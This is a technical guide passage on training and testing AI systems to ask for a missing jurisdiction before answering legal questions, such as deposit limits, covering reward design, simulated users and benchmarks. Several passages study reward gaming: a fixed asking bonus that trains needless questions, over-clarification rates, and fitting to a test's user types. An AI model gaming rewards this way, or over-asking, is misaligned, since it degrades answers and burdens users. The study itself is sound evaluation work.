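- the date when someone last checked the source

Han and colleagues report that Minnesota last updated the policy page they used for their cards on November 8, 2024, and that they accessed it on May 21, 2026. These dates help identify the version they used, but the rule may not have taken effect on the day the state updated the page.

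When a rule changes, the developer should add an end date to the old card, write a new card and regenerate every example whose applicable date falls under the new rule. Old examples remain correct if they have a fixed date. For instance, a question about a deposit paid in May 2024 still has the same answer, and keeping that example teaches the model to apply old law to old cases.

Correcting the file doesn't correct a model that has already trained on it. The model may keep giving old limits, as Claude sometimes did in Feng's Medicaid test. To reduce this risk, the developer can include the relevant law in each example as if the assistant had just looked it up. Some examples should come in pairs, with the same question but the old law in one and the new law in the other, so that the model has to read the text to get both right.

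## Training with reinforcement learning

The preference methods described so far mostly train the model on pairs of replies that the developer has scored in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model practises whole conversations and learns from its own latest attempts, including mistakes that nobody thought to include in the examples.

### The training loop

Suppose a tenant asks the earlier question about renting a retired teacher's only rental home, but leaves out that the house is in Fresno. The correct answer is still two months' rent, but only the simulated user has the location. One round of training works as follows:

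1. The model starts several separate conversations from the same question. It chooses its words partly at random, so it asks for the state in some, asks about something else in others, and answers immediately in the rest.
2. If the model asks something, the simulated user replies from the hidden facts.
3. The model asks again or gives a final answer.
4. A program or another model scores each conversation.
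5. The algorithm makes the choices in the better conversations more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

Most of the methods below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant, which compares each conversation only with others that began with the same question. If a conversation scores r, its advantage is

A = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The basic version gives this same advantage to every token the model wrote in the conversation.

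### Why scoring only the final answer is not enough

The simplest reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that in one conversation the model asks for the state, the user says "California", and the model overlooks the small-landlord exception and answers "one month's rent". It scores 0. In another conversation it asks whether the house has a garden, then guesses "two months' rent" and scores 1. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to ask about the garden and less likely to ask about the state. Asking for the state should still earn a higher reward on average, but the model may need a great many conversations to learn that.

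The model also learns nothing from a group in which every conversation gets the same score, because every advantage is then zero. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that early in training this happened in 31% to 42% of groups in two sets of shorter tasks, and in 76% to 81% of groups in long customer-service tasks.

*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) adds a reward for good clarification, but only if the final answer is correct, to avoid rewarding misleading reasoning. An assistant that asks for the user's state but then gets the rule wrong would receive no reward.

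A fixed bonus for asking creates the opposite problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, asking earns a bonus of 0.3, and the tenant has already mentioned Fresno. The model is right 90% of the time if it answers directly and 80% of the time if it first asks an unnecessary question. Its average reward is 0.9 for answering directly and 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 for asking first, so it learns to ask even though its answers get worse. No study in this section trained a model with a fixed bonus, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the incentive exists whenever the bonus is larger than the loss of accuracy.

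One solution is to reward a clarifying question only if it is about a missing fact. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), each training question comes with a list of its missing facts. A clarifying question earns 0.8 if it covers at least one of them and 1.0 if it covers them all, but loses 0.8 if it covers none. Answering too early loses 2.0. At the last turn, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and asking another question loses 2. Writing a list for every training question takes a lot of work, but a developer who generates cases from the rule, as in PSEBench, would already have the lists.

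### How CIGAsk scores a question

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li et al., September 2026) introduces CIGAsk, which adds two rewards to the score for the final answer. Counterfactual information gain rewards useful questions, and the asymmetric ambiguity bonus depends on whether the model should have asked.

To calculate the information gain, a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, processes the conversation with and without the user's reply. Each time, it gives a probability for the correct answer, y*:

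IG = log P(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y* | conversation without the reply)

The logarithm is natural. Li and colleagues limit the result to between −0.5 and 2.0 and multiply it by 0.3.

The bonus uses a label that marks each training question as ambiguous or clear:

| | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

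Suppose that the frozen copy gives "two months' rent" a probability of 10% without the reply and 60% once the tenant has replied "California". The information gain is

log 0.60 − log 0.10 = log 6 ≈ 1.79

and multiplying by 0.3 gives about 0.54. The question was ambiguous and the model asked, so the bonus is +0.3.

CIGAsk combines the final-answer score with the bonus, calculates the advantage as in GRPO, and applies it to everything the model wrote. It standardises the information gain separately and applies it only to the clarifying question. The table shows the result for a group of five conversations, assuming that the reply about the garden lowers the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 9%. The last two columns use the population standard deviation.

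| Conversation | Final answer | Bonus | Information gain × 0.3 | Credit for the question | Credit for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the state, answers two months | 1 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 1.75 | 1.05 |
| Asks for the state, answers one month | 0 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.12 | −0.59 |
| Asks about the garden, guesses two months | 1 | 0.3 | −0.03 | −0.37 | 1.05 |
| Guesses two months | 1 | −0.3 | None | None | 0.07 |
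| Answers one month | 0 | −0.3 | None | None | −1.57 |

The model now gets positive credit for asking for the state, even when its answer is wrong, and negative credit for asking about the garden, even when its guess is right.

The bonus also pushes the model towards asking, because a direct answer to a clear question earns no bonus. Let a be the model's estimate of the chance that a question is ambiguous. The expected bonus is 0.3(2a − 1) for asking and −0.3a for answering, so on the bonus alone the model should ask when a is above one third. If a direct answer to a clear question also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one half.

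For legal questions, a developer would also need to change how CIGAsk scores the final answer. The table uses scores of 1 and 0, but on two of their three datasets Li and colleagues measured how many words the answer shares with the correct one. If the program ignores apostrophes, "one month's rent" would score 0.67 when the correct answer is "two months' rent", because two of the three words match.

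### What CIGAsk achieved

Li and colleagues trained separate models on three existing datasets. PACIFIC has questions about tables and text in company reports, 16% of them ambiguous. AbgCoQA has conversations about short passages, in which 22% of the questions are ambiguous. AmbigNQ has general-knowledge questions, 79% of them ambiguous. The researchers used the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and GPT-4o played the user. They first trained each model on about 1,300 example conversations, then ran up to 300 rounds of reinforcement learning with five conversations per question. The reinforcement learning took about 22 hours on eight H100 chips for the larger model.

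The table shows the larger model's results on PACIFIC. Scores are word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100.

| System | Score | Score after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 31.2 | None | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to ask first every time | 17.7 | 17.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 48.1 | 41.8 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Example conversations only | 58.1 | None | 0% | 0% |
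| Reinforcement learning, final answer only | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With information gain but no bonus | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the bonus but no information gain | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk (both) | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus mainly taught the model when to ask, and the information gain improved its answers after asking. But rewarding only the final answer produced about half of the improvement over the example conversations, even though the model asked hardly any clarifying questions.

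The model trained on examples alone never asked a clarifying question. Su and Healey's small models asked for clarification on most ambiguous questions after similar training, so this failure may come from the particular examples Li and colleagues used.

CIGAsk also asked far more often than it needed to. Most PACIFIC questions are clear, so a 26% rate on those produces a lot of unnecessary questions. If 16% of the test questions were ambiguous, about 61% of the model's clarifying questions were unnecessary:

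(0.84 × 0.26) ÷ (0.84 × 0.26 + 0.16 × 0.873) ≈ 0.61

The same method did much better with Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. By the same calculation, about 17% of its requests for clarification were unnecessary. Gemma's score was 77.4, slightly lower than Qwen's.

On 500 AbgCoQA questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.4, up from 63.8 with examples alone. On 500 AmbigNQ questions, its share of exact answers rose from 10.9% to 51.1%. The PACIFIC model also kept its general knowledge. On two sets of ordinary factual questions, it scored about as well as the original Qwen model when it had to answer directly. When it could ask for clarification, it did so on only 5.6% of the questions in one set and 9.4% in the other.

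All these results come from single training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Small changes had large and sometimes odd effects. A bonus of 0.3 gave a PACIFIC score of 79.5, compared with 70.2 for a bonus of 0.1 and 70.3 for 0.5. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 should have encouraged the model to ask about ambiguous questions, but it asked about fewer of them.

The same caution applies to the frozen copy. When Li and colleagues calculated the information gain with the model being trained, the score fell to 60.7. They argue that a model shouldn't grade questions while training is changing how it grades them. But InfoPO worked even though it calculates its reward with the model being trained. It rewards a question if the user's reply changes what the model does next, and gives this reward more weight when the final scores in a group are similar. On a programming benchmark,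 a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way completed 42.6% of tasks, compared with 35.2% for the next-best training method.

### A separate model that asks the questions

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of a larger one. The larger model is an agent that handles shop orders or airline bookings through software tools. Each time the agent uses a tool, the small model then either asks the customer one question or does nothing.

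The reward is the change in the average log-probability of each token in a written statement of the customer's goal, G*, which has L tokens:

R = [log P(G* | history, question, reply) − log P(G* | history)] ÷ L

In one example, a customer wants to exchange some trainers. If the assistant asks how they want to pay, the customer gives a gift card number, which raises the average from −3.26 to −2.62 and earns a reward of about 0.65. Asking them to confirm the size and colour they have already given earns −0.05. Doing nothing earns 0, so training doesn't need a separate bonus or labels marking requests as ambiguous.

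Without its bonus, CIGAsk rarely asked questions, but this method worked without one. This is possibly because the two models started with opposite habits. CIGAsk's model never asked questions after its example conversations, while Qwen3-1.7B asked an average of 4.2 per task before training reduced that to 1.3.

Deng and colleagues trained a questioner only on shop tasks, then tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, average success rose from 15.4% without clarification to 17.8%. When another model judged the quality of the questions instead, success on airline tasks fell from 14.3% to 8.0%. Across five agents, the trained questioner raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%.

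These gains are small, partly because missing information wasn't the main difficulty. Even when the customer stated the whole goal at the start, the Qwen3-8B agent succeeded only 18% of the time. In one failure, the agent upgraded a booking before the customer clarified the budget and without the confirmation the airline's rules required. Similarly, a legal assistant could identify the right state and still apply the wrong rule.

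This reward would also need changing for legal questions, because it applies to any detail of the user's goal. If the hidden description mentioned three bedrooms, a question about bedrooms would earn a reward even though the number of bedrooms doesn't affect the deposit limit. CIGAsk avoids this by measuring the probability of the correct answer.

### Which facts matter, and which ones users know

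Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) took a third approach for software engineering. They measured which missing facts cause failure and which questions users can answer, then built a reward from the results.

The researchers sorted the information in 500 reports of software problems into six categories, such as error messages and steps to reproduce the fault. GPT-5 rewrote each report three times with different categories removed. An AI programmer fixed 23.7% of the problems when given 700 of the rewritten reports, compared with 43.8% when given the full reports.

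The researchers then used Shapley values, which divide a result among the factors that contributed to it, to estimate how much each category mattered. Error information ranked first at 0.183, followed by details of how to make the fix at 0.098, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the order is tentative. Importance didn't follow frequency, since software versions and settings ranked third but were missing from only 3% of a sample of 112 vague reports. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which was missing from 65% of reports and which from 33%, error information or expected behaviour.

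The researchers had GPT-5 and a smaller version write clarifying questions to find out what users can answer. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the information it asked for and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for specific things users could see or do, such as "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed). Unanswerable ones often asked about the program's internal workings.

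Running the AI programmer after every practice question would have been too slow, so the reward is the average of four scores, for questions that:

- don't ask for information already in the report
- aren't repetitive or generic
- are answerable
- concern an important category

A set of questions that does badly on one score gets no reward for the later scores. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples, then used this reward to train it on 1,000 more reports. They tested the resulting model, CLARITI, on 250 reports.

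| Who asks the questions | Problems fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the importance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three reports, but it asked 41% fewer questions. Removing the answerability score undid almost all of the benefit. Even in the full version, only 37% of questions were answerable, although real users may know more than they put in a report.

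Both measurements have close equivalents for deposits. Comparing the legal answers for different cases already shows which facts matter, so there is no need to estimate importance from hundreds of failures. The share of tenants who could answer a question is r in the decision rule. An important question has no value if nobody can answer it, so multiplying the two measurements, as r(1 − g)H does, would make more sense than averaging them.

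### Applying this to a missing jurisdiction

None of these studies trained a model specifically to ask for a missing jurisdiction. CIGAsk's financial questions typically leave out a year or the type of expense. Some of AmbigNQ's general-knowledge questions probably have different answers in different countries, but Li and colleagues don't report results for them separately. *RPS* (2026) is the closest in subject. It uses reinforcement learning to choose prompts for a simulated first meeting between a lawyer and a client, but it aims to gather the facts of the case, not to find out which jurisdiction's law applies.

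The basic skill probably carries over, because "Which year?" and "Which state?" are both short questions about a fact that most users know. But a financial table may list 2018 and 2019 next to each other, which shows the model that the answer depends on the year, while nothing in the tenant's message shows that deposit limits vary by state. AmbigNQ is a better guide here because its questions come without a table or passage.

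CIGAsk's information gain also depends on the frozen copy having learned the law. Suppose it has learned California's usual one-month limit but not the exception for small landlords. The reply "California" might then lower the probability of "two months' rent" from 10% to 5%. The information gain would be log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, which the lower limit raises to −0.5, and asking the right question would reduce the reward by 0.15. This could happen often, since Feng found that current models get many state income limits wrong. To prevent it, the developer can give the frozen copy the rules for all the likely states in both calculations, so that the reply is the only difference between them.

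The labels need the same care. For a tenant renting from a large company in either California or New York, the question about the limit should be labeled clear. If a developer labels every question without a state as ambiguous, the bonus will teach the model to ask even when the reply can't change the answer. Before doing any of this, a developer could try SPEC's checklist, which needs no training.

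### Simulated users who know too much

If a simulated user is too helpful, the model can learn to ask vague questions. In Deng and colleagues' early experiments, the simulated customer answered questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of the hidden goal, and the model soon asked little else. The researchers solved this by training with a stricter customer, who replied "No, that's all" to such questions. CIGAsk's simulated user similarly responds to vague questions by asking the model to be more specific, and it is not allowed to mention any figures because they could give away the answer.

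An unreliable simulated user also makes training less effective. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, CIGAsk's score on PACIFIC fell from 79.5 to 67.7. In a check of eight cases, only one of the small model's replies matched the hidden facts. In one of the mismatches, it answered "Research and development" when the user meant selling and administrative expenses. A 7-billion-parameter model got all eight right and was almost as good for training as GPT-4o.

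A simulated user who always knows the answer causes a subtler problem, because the model never finds out that some questions are useless in practice. The earlier calculation for California tenants, few of whom know how many homes the landlord owns, comes out differently if they always know. The expected losses are:

| First reply | Simulated tenant always knows | One real tenant in ten knows |
|---|---|---|
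| Ask how many homes the landlord owns | 1 | 6.4 |
| Give both limits | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Asking how many homes the landlord owns clearly works better in training, so the model learns to ask. But real tenants would usually answer "I don't know", and the model would then do much worse than if it had given both limits. The developer should therefore have nine in ten simulated tenants say they don't know the number, though nearly all should know which state the home is in. Some should also give the wrong place, like the student who answers "Houston" when asked about a flat in Brooklyn.

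Simulated users also write differently from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 29% of real customers' messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and that GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. It calls such simulated users an "easy mode".

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether this affects training. They trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user. In a study with 283 people who used the assistants for writing tasks, the copy trained with an ordinary model playing the user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulated user that had itself learned from real people's messages won 58.1%. Using a larger model to play the user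 didn't significantly help. In a separate automated test, the choice of simulated user made no significant difference on maths and programming, where there is usually a correct answer. The choice may therefore matter less for questions about deposit limits than for writing tasks such as blog posts.

Training with an ordinary model as the user can still produce better questions for real people. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained Qwen3-8B to ask about details missing from a request for an image. With simulated users, the share of missing details it recovered rose from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask questions, it did no better than before training, so the gain came from its questions. Then 76 people tried to recreate a picture with help from either the trained or the untrained model. With the trained model,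 they got closer to the picture, answered 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, and took about a minute and a half less.

But the participants could look at the picture throughout, so they could answer almost any question about it. A tenant who needs to know how many homes the landlord owns has nothing similar to look at. The participants could also stop whenever they liked. M R and colleagues had tried to prepare for this by training another version with simulated users who lost patience at random. It did no better than the ordinary version, even when both were tested with impatient simulated users. They suspect that real people stop once they feel they have said enough, which a random cutoff doesn't imitate. Zhang and colleagues, who built DLawBench, suggest simulating clients whose behaviour changes during the conversation. A tenant might willingly answer one question about the home, then become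 impatient if the next seems unrelated to the deposit.

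## Testing whether the assistant asks when it should

A useful test of this training includes questions that don't need clarification and runs each conversation through to the final answer. Counting clarifying questions isn't enough, because an assistant that asks everyone for their state will ask every tenant who left it out, but it will also unnecessarily ask people who want a recipe.

### Building the test

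The test could work as follows:

1. Write complete questions with fixed dates and have a lawyer check the answers.
2. Remove one material fact from each to make an incomplete version, and confirm that a different value of that fact would change the answer.
3. Add questions where the place is irrelevant or the user has already given it.
4. Give a simulated user the missing fact, and run each incomplete question several times with different values.
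5. Score separately whether the assistant notices the gap, names the right fact, withholds a definite answer until it has that fact, and reaches the correct final answer.
6. Have people check a sample of the scores.

The test questions should be new to the model, and ideally cover a subject left out of training. For example, a model trained on questions about deposits could be tested on notice periods. If it is tested only on deposits, it may pass just because it has learned to ask about the state whenever it sees the word "deposit".

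Pairing each complete question with an incomplete version exposes an assistant that always asks or always answers. *EvOrderBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell the order of events from video frames, and some of its inputs don't contain enough evidence to tell. A model that always replied "unclear" would be right 48.7% of the time, but it would score zero if it had to get both halves of a pair right, one with enough evidence and one without. Gemma 4 12B scored 62.3% overall but got both halves right in only 33.5% of these pairs. In a deposit test, the assistant would earn credit for a pair only if it answered when the tenant mentioned Fresno and asked when the tenant didn't.

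The questions in step 3 should seem to depend on location but not actually depend on it. For example, someone who asks how to renew a US green card doesn't need to name a state, because immigration law is federal, and neither does someone who wants a lease clause translated into Spanish. If the test has only legal questions, the developer won't find out whether the assistant has also started asking for a location when people ask about other topics.

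Some of the simulated users should be anxious or withdrawn, like the clients Zhang and colleagues used in DLawBench, and some shouldn't know the answer to the assistant's question.

### Four separate scores

The table shows how several assistants scored on the earlier question about the retired teacher's house, with "in Fresno" removed. The correct answer is two months' rent.

| What the assistant does | Notices the gap | Names the right fact | Withholds a premature answer | Correct final answer |
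|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "two months' rent" | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mentions that details may be missing, then answers "one month's rent" | Yes | No | No | No |
| Explains that the limit depends on the state, then answers only "one month's rent" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Asks for "more details" and never gives an answer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Asks for the state, then answers "one month's rent" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
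| Asks for the state, then answers "two months' rent" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the developer scored only the final answer, the lucky guess in the first row would score as well as the answer in the last row. The developer could expose the guess by also running the question with the house in Queens, Austin and Leeds, because the guess is right only for Fresno. The fifth assistant asks well but doesn't know or can't find California's exception for small landlords, so more training in asking wouldn't help it.

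A conditional answer can get all four marks without a clarifying question. It gets the first three if it explains that the limit depends on the state and gives the limit for each likely state, and the fourth if it includes the right limit for the tenant's case.

### Assessing the gap and conducting the conversation

An assistant may fail to ask because it doesn't know what is missing, or because it handles the conversation badly. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for these two problems separately. Its benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge.

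In the first test, the model sees a problem and estimates how many facts it still needs. In the second, it picks the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer. Only the third test involves a conversation, in which the model asks for one fact at a time, receives each answer, and decides when to stop.

The number of questions an assistant needs to ask can depend on the user's replies. A tenant in Texas may need to name only the state, while one in California may also have to answer two questions about the small-landlord exception. A test should therefore allow up to three questions without requiring all three for every tenant.

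On logic puzzles, models almost never mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one (0.6% of the time on average). But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked the exact set of missing facts more than 40% of the time when there were two, or 20% when there were three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little. Models could solve the puzzles when they had all the facts, so the difficulty was working out what to ask for.

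For the conversations, Huang and colleagues score "final sufficiency", which is whether the facts the model has gathered leave only one possible answer, regardless of whether the model then gives it. On MediQ, a medical benchmark they cite, a 30-billion-parameter model got roughly 60% to 70% of cases right from the incomplete information alone. A developer who measured only final accuracy on MediQ would greatly overestimate how well that model asks questions.

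An assistant that assumes New York law could give a Californian the correct limit on a rental deposit without asking where they live, since New York's limit is usually right in California too. Checking final sufficiency, meaning whether the assistant had the information it needed when it answered, would show that it had never established which law applied.

A poor first question made little difference for most models. In the logic puzzles, Huang and colleagues compared conversations where the first question was useful with those where only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the two groups ended with sufficient information at rates within five percentage points of each other. A test that stops after the first question would miss cases where the model recovers with its second.

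The order of questions mattered in medicine, where one finding determines which examination is relevant next. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they gathered every necessary fact. Law is often similar, because the jurisdiction determines which other facts matter.

A developer can find out whether a model asks badly or uses the replies badly by giving the same finished conversation to several models and comparing their answers. Huang and colleagues did this with 20 Questions and found that stronger models identified the hidden object more reliably from identical dialogues. None of their problems is about law, and their main models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer the latest, so the design of the test is more useful here than the scores.

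### Precision, recall and F2

Suppose a test has 100 questions that need clarification and 100 that don't. Precision is the share of the assistant's clarifying questions that were needed. Recall is the share of the 100 incomplete questions where it asked. A common way to combine precision P and recall R is

F2 = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives recall more weight than precision. Each needed question the assistant fails to ask lowers the score as much as four unnecessary questions.

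An assistant that always asks has a precision of 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 and a recall of 1, so

F2 = (5 × 0.5 × 1) ÷ (4 × 0.5 + 1) = 2.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.83

The table compares it with two more selective assistants.

| Assistant | Asked when needed | Asked when not needed | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Asks often | 95 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
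| Asks selectively | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The assistant that always asks gets a higher F2 score than the selective one, although it doesn't distinguish questions that need clarification from those that don't. Favouring recall is reasonable for legal questions, but a developer who saw only the F2 scores wouldn't know that one assistant had interrupted every user. A recall-weighted score therefore needs to be reported with the over-asking rate, which is the share of questions needing no clarification where the assistant asks anyway. Here the rates are 100%, 40% and 10%.

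The over-asking rate also helps a developer predict what will happen in real use, where far fewer than half of all questions may need clarification. Suppose only 5% do. If the selective assistant keeps the same two rates, about 70% of its clarifying questions will be unnecessary:

(0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 0.70

The assistant's precision was 0.89 in the test but would be about 0.30 in use. Precision and F2 both depend on the mix of questions, so they aren't comparable across tests with different mixes. The over-asking rate is also only an estimate. If an assistant asks unnecessarily on 10 of 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 6% to 17%.

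### InsufficiencyBench

*InsufficiencyBench* (2026) is the closest published test to this design. It has 58 complete legal questions and 144 variants that leave out facts that matter. The questions cover six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions, and practising attorneys annotated them.

The benchmark sorts missing elements into eight categories and three types of failure, called "switch", "gating" and "fatal prerequisite". The names suggest the following meanings:

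- A switch is a fact that selects between different rules. For a deposit, the state is a switch between California's limit and the absence of one in Texas.
- A gating fact determines whether a rule or exception applies at all, as the landlord's holdings do for California's small-landlord exception.
- A fatal prerequisite is a requirement that defeats the user's claim if it isn't met. For example, a strong case may be worthless if the deadline to file it has passed.

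None of the ten frontier models tested scored above 0.46 on F2 for identifying the missing elements. The median recall was 0.44, so a typical model found fewer than half of them. Models either hedged indiscriminately or answered using made-up assumptions without saying so. No model both answered complete questions directly and, when a question was incomplete, identified the gaps and qualified its answer.

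InsufficiencyBench's F2 measures whether the assistant named the right missing elements, while the F2 in the table above measures whether it was right to seek clarification. If InsufficiencyBench had scored only the decision to ask, a model that flagged all 202 items would have scored about 0.93, because 144 of them are deficient.

Naming the missing facts is much harder. Suppose a deposit question omits the state and the landlord's holdings, and the assistant lists the state, the tenant's income, the number of bedrooms and the age of the building. It has found one of the two missing facts and added three irrelevant ones, so its precision is 0.25, its recall is 0.5, and its F2 is about 0.42. An assistant that listed every fact it could think of would have perfect recall, but its precision would fall with each irrelevant fact.

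Scoring the assistant on which missing facts it names can also penalise good behaviour. If the assistant asks only for the state, its recall is 0.5 and its F2 is 0.56, even though it is right to ask for the state first when the landlord's holdings matter only in California. Developers who use this kind of score should apply it to the whole conversation, or separately ask the model to list everything that could matter.

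The overall results are strong evidence that current models handle incomplete legal questions badly. But these results combine all eight categories, so they don't show how well models do when only the jurisdiction is missing. The benchmark also covers only the United States, so it doesn't test whether a model notices that the user might be in another country.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called Query Sufficiency, which the information company Thomson Reuters built with legal experts. It has 144 incomplete legal questions, each missing one to six elements. One question, about a goat that injured two farmhands, omits who owns the goat and which state's law applies. A model gets credit for naming a missing element, asking about it or giving a conditional answer. The score falls if the model flags elements that aren't missing, but because every question is incomplete,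 the test can't measure how often a model asks for clarification when it should simply answer.

### Unstated American defaults

A test can also check whether an answer assumes a country without saying so. For *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 English questions that people had asked chatbots about subjects such as health, money and law. They scored answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on several criteria, including bias towards the United States.

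The grader first looks for evidence of a jurisdiction in the question, such as the name of a state, a US tax form or Britain's National Health Service. Without such evidence, the answer fails if it presents American agencies, laws or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere. It passes if it clearly acknowledges that the information is American, or tells the user to check local rules. One question was whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers. The assistant said yes and listed the tax agency, the Department of Agriculture and other parts of the US government, without mentioning that its answer was about the United States.

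Answers failed this criterion 9.1% of the time without web search and 13.1% with it. The increase may not be real, because the researchers tested only whether search reduced failures. Search reduced them significantly for Gemini but not for the other two models. It isn't a reliable remedy, perhaps because searching a question that names no country can easily return American pages.

The failure rate for legal questions could be much higher. Only 247 of the 3,077 questions (8%) are about law, and many of the others, such as one about foods high in protein, have the same answer everywhere.

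The rule is useful because it penalises an unstated assumption even when the assistant might have guessed the country correctly. But it needs two changes to test clarification. First, it should penalise unstated assumptions about any place, since the Brown University audit found that models often assume China when the question is in Chinese. Second, it should distinguish between passing answers. "The limit is one month's rent, but check your local rules" passes, even though it doesn't say which place's limit it gives. The developer should record whether each answer states its scope, asks for the place, gives several rules or only adds a general warning.

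### Conversations with difficult users

Some assistants ask a good first question and then keep asking when they should answer. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,120 short conversations, made by continuing each of 1,020 ambiguous questions with six types of simulated user. At each turn, the model must either ask or answer. It under-clarifies if it answers when it should ask, and over-clarifies if it asks when it should answer.

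The table shows how often four of the ten models chose correctly.

| User's reply | Usual correct choice | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 69.2% | 36.8% | 48.7% | 96.6% |
| Vague or partial | Ask | 81.9% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 36.5% |
| Off the subject | Ask | 89.1% | 96.1% | 94.5% | 60.3% |
| Contradictory | Ask | 82.0% | 91.9% | 97.4% | 42.4% |
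| Factually wrong | Ask | 69.9% | 93.7% | 83.7% | 38.8% |
| Refuses to clarify | Answer | 40.7% | 35.6% | 14.5% | 72.9% |
| Average | | 72.1% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 57.9% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models generally answer too early. That is true of Qwen2.5 7B, but Claude and Gemini mostly made the opposite mistake, often asking again after a user had given a precise reply or refused to say more. The average score doesn't show this because asking another question is correct for four of the six types of user. A model that always asked would average about 67%, better than both Qwen2.5 7B and OpenAI's o3, which scored 64.2%.

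The researchers also found that accuracy fell as conversations went on. Qwen2.5 7B chose correctly 87.4% of the time on the first turn and 20.9% on the third. Gemini's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 64.4% on the second turn, then rose to 79.7% on the third. But the precise and refusing users have no third turn, so the third turn covers a different mix of users from the first.

A test for a legal assistant should allow a conditional answer as a third choice, besides asking a question or answering directly, especially when a user won't name their state. The developer also needs to check the content of each question. If a user says "I'm in Houston" and the assistant asks about the tenant's income, it has asked a question but still hasn't established where the flat is.

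Developers can also fit an assistant too closely to a test's simulated users. Luo and colleagues built a system that guesses which of the six types of user it is talking to, and it raised Qwen2.5 7B's average from 57.9% to 88.0%. The gain is large, but the system used the same six types as the test. Developers should reserve at least one type of user for the final test.

### Errors in grading

Graders can mistake disclaimers for clarifying questions. Suppose an assistant asks no questions and adds "Laws vary, so consult a lawyer" to 80% of its answers, whether or not a fact is missing. On the test of 200 questions, a grader that counted this sentence as clarification would give the assistant a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.8 and an F2 of 0.71. Counting question marks also fails, because an offer such as "Would you like me to draft a letter to your landlord?" doesn't ask for a missing fact.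 The grader should be required to quote the clarifying question and name the fact it asks for. The developer can check the grader by giving it answers that contain only disclaimers and offers of help.

A model that grades answers may share the assumptions it is supposed to detect. In WildSEEK, GPT-5.4-mini graded GPT-5.4, and in ClarifyMT-Bench, GPT-4.1 graded the quality of its own questions and those of other models. For Query Sufficiency, Chen and colleagues used a Qwen model to grade models they had built from other Qwen models. A grader that assumes American law applies could easily accept "The limit is one month's rent" as a complete answer.

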